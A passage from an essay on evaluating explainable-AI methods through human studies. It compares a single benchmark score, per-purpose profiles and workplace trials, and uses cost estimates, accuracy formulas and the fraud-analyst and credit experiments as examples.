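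The experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations and no explanation at all. The explanations people could act on improved people's scores, but survey answers did not differ significantly between the three.

Adding model errors distorts overall accuracy, but separate figures solve that problem. If people are right in a share $C$ of cases where the AI is right, and in a share $R$ of cases where it is wrong, their accuracy with an AI that makes errors at rate $e$ is

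$$A(e) = (1-e)\,C + e\,R$$

Suppose that explanations raise $C$ from 85 to 90 per cent and lower $R$ from 50 to 40 per cent. Accuracy then falls from 67.5 to 65 per cent in a test where the AI is wrong half the time, but rises from 81.5 to 85 per cent in a workplace where it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With these figures, explanations help whenever the AI's error rate is below a third, so a bank that knows its AI's error rate can work out how explanations would affect accuracy.

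This calculation assumes that people behave the same way at both error rates, but they may become more suspicious of an AI that is often wrong. The Dagstuhl participants worried about this and advised including only three errors in 20 images, which gives each person very few chances to catch one. A reasonable compromise would be to show most people six errors in 20 images and a smaller group errors at the normal rate, to check whether the two groups behave differently.

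The credit results from *OpenHEXAI* show why it helps to report the two kinds of wrong decision separately. With SHAP, people rejected a correct prediction in 4.4 per cent of all cases, down from 14.3 per cent. They accepted a wrong prediction in 19.8 per cent, down only from 23.4 per cent. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from accepting the AI's correct predictions more often. This makes SHAP more useful to a bank that wants more correct decisions overall than to one that employs people mainly to catch the AI's mistakes.

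Retention matters when the purpose is learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite a system that gave students homework hints. Its designers could judge it by the students' later test scores. A radiologist who relies on a new explanation for every scan may not need to remember any of them, so a benchmark should report retention separately instead of adding it to every score.

A benchmark should also publish individual answers. Guo and colleagues had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews because the dataset did not include the ones people had seen. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing every item, response and test condition, since averages can hide faulty questions. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for documenting new measures, and *OpenHEXAI* has a similar one for user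 studies. Documentation lets other researchers find out what went wrong with a bad measure.

### What it would cost

Take a benchmark with five tasks and eight conditions for each: no explanation, a placebo, a bare hint and five explanation methods. With 50 lay participants in each condition at £3 each, payments come to

$$5 \times 8 \times 50 \times £3 = £6{,}000$$

This is reasonable pay for a session of 15 to 20 minutes, but the figure leaves out website fees, pilot studies and the researchers' own salaries. If professionals charged £100 for a session, 2,000 of them would cost £200,000, and in many professions it would be hard to find that many.

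The cheap version can detect only fairly large effects. Fifty people making 20 decisions each provide 1,000 decisions per condition. If about 70 per cent are correct, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about four points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Each person sees six AI errors, so the margin for the rate of catching them is about eight points. The cheap version could therefore detect an effect as large as SHAP's on the credit task, but not a three-point advantage over a placebo. Halving the margins would require four times as many people and cost £24,000.

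Researchers could save money by using simulations to discard weak methods and testing only the best few with professionals. Computational scores are less suitable for this screening. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of analysts doing high-stakes work, participants did not find explanations with higher standard scores clearer, or feel more confident with them. They were less confident with explanations that used fewer inputs, although designers often assume that these are easier to understand. But these are self-reports, so this comparison does not show whether the scores predict good decisions.

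### One score for everything

A single score would give researchers something to beat. Orgad and colleagues note that new machine learning methods must improve on established benchmarks, while research on explaining models has no clear signal of success. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) argues that explanations used in high-stakes settings need general standards of credibility, but also benchmarks for particular domains. Guo and colleagues' framework could provide a common unit, the share of the available improvement that people achieve, which was three eighths in the biopsy example.

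But a common unit doesn't make the tasks equally relevant to every reader, and the choice of tasks can change which method ranks first. If LIME, SHAP and GAM were ranked by their average human accuracy on the two tasks in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, LIME would come first with 58.7 per cent. A developer who used that ranking to choose a method for finding faulty data would pick the one that did worst on that task. If the benchmark included a second data-fault task with the same results, SHAP would come first with 58.7 per cent and LIME last with 55.1.

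*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found this problem on a much larger scale in a related field, the study of how AI models treat their users. It used 48,540 simulated conversations and 26 benchmarks. Some comparisons between models depended on which benchmarks the researchers included and how they weighted them, and the paper argues against using a single score.

A single score would also be easy to game. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, people who always follow it score 90 per cent, which is higher than both groups in the example above. A team could therefore win by writing explanations that persuade people to drop every objection.

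### A profile of scores for each purpose

A profile would keep the tests and controls the same for everyone but report the results separately for each purpose. A method might have one row for debugging, another for decisions under time pressure and another for audits, each with figures for accuracy, correct switching, correct resistance and time. The Dagstuhl participants took a similar view of the criteria, considering reliance, for example, irrelevant to auditing but central to decision support. A buyer who cares about several purposes can still weight the rows, as Liao and colleagues proposed, and the weights will be explicit.

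Teams could game a profile by advertising only their best row. The organisers would have to make teams report every row that applies to their method, and keep some test cases secret. Correct switching and correct resistance are harder to game together, because an explanation that merely persuades people raises correct switching but lowers correct resistance. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of computational scores, lists practical thresholds and ways of combining scores as open questions, and these questions are also open for behavioural measures. For example, a hospital that learns a method improves resistance by four points still has to decide whether that is enough.

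A profile also can't guarantee that results transfer to a new task. Someone whose task isn't in the benchmark would have to pick the most similar row. Doshi-Velez and Kim's factors were supposed to measure that similarity, but the £6,000 benchmark is too small to estimate them. It has 25 combinations of task and method, while a model with three factors requires estimating 30 numbers. Researchers could add tasks over time and check whether the existing rows predict the results for each new one. If the predictions repeatedly fail, a small set of factors probably can't account for the results.

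### Local trials only

The third view is that only a trial in the actual workplace can show whether an explanation helps. The two experiments on fraud analysts are good evidence for this. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with the same online retailer and the same analysts as Jesus and colleagues, but reached a different conclusion after making the test more realistic. They reduced the share of fraudulent transactions from 50 per cent to the real rate of 15 per cent and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two groups of placebo explanations.

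Amarasinghe and colleagues measured lost money instead of accuracy. An analyst who approves a $2,000 fraud and one who approves a $20 fraud are equally accurate, but their mistakes don't cost the same. If transaction $i$ is worth $v_i$, the share of possible revenue lost is

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{blocked, legitimate}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{approved, fraudulent}} \alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

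Here $\alpha$ is the cost of approving a fraud relative to its value, $\beta$ is the chance that a blocked customer abandons the purchase, $\delta$ is the chance that she never returns, and $\lambda$ is the value of her future purchases relative to the present sale. These parameters would differ for another retailer, so a method that saved money for one retailer could lose money for another.

A workplace trial is difficult to game if it measures what the organisation cares about, although a company that sells explanation software might still choose a flattering measure. The larger drawback is that every organisation has to start from scratch. The fraud experiments used three analysts, and few employers can spare staff for trials with seven conditions and 500 transactions in each. If each employer chose its own controls and measures, the results would be as hard to compare as those in the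 existing literature. Local trials make most sense as a final check on the few methods that did well in a shared benchmark, using the same controls but costs that fit the workplace.

### Purposes without a right answer

All three approaches struggle when nobody knows the right answer. An applicant who is refused a loan may want an explanation so that she can contest the decision, but it is unclear what counts as a successful challenge, because nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Stumpf and colleagues add that some kinds of fairness concern how the bank reached its decision and what it told the applicant, and that current explanations of the model can't settle whether the bank was fair in these ways.

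Experimenters can partly test contestability by planting errors in refusal letters and counting how often people object to them. They should also count objections to letters without errors, because otherwise an explanation that made everyone suspicious would get full marks. A single common score would have to either leave out contestability or treat this partial test as complete. A profile could include the planted-error results with a note that they do not measure whether the decision was fair.

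A local trial could also record how many appeals succeed, but that number depends on the people who hear the appeals as well as on the explanation. If a bank rejects nearly every appeal, even an excellent explanation will appear to have failed, and an independent panel would have to review the cases to find out why. The panel's members might disagree about whether a bank may count five years in a job in someone's favour, and adding participants to the trial would not resolve that disagreement.
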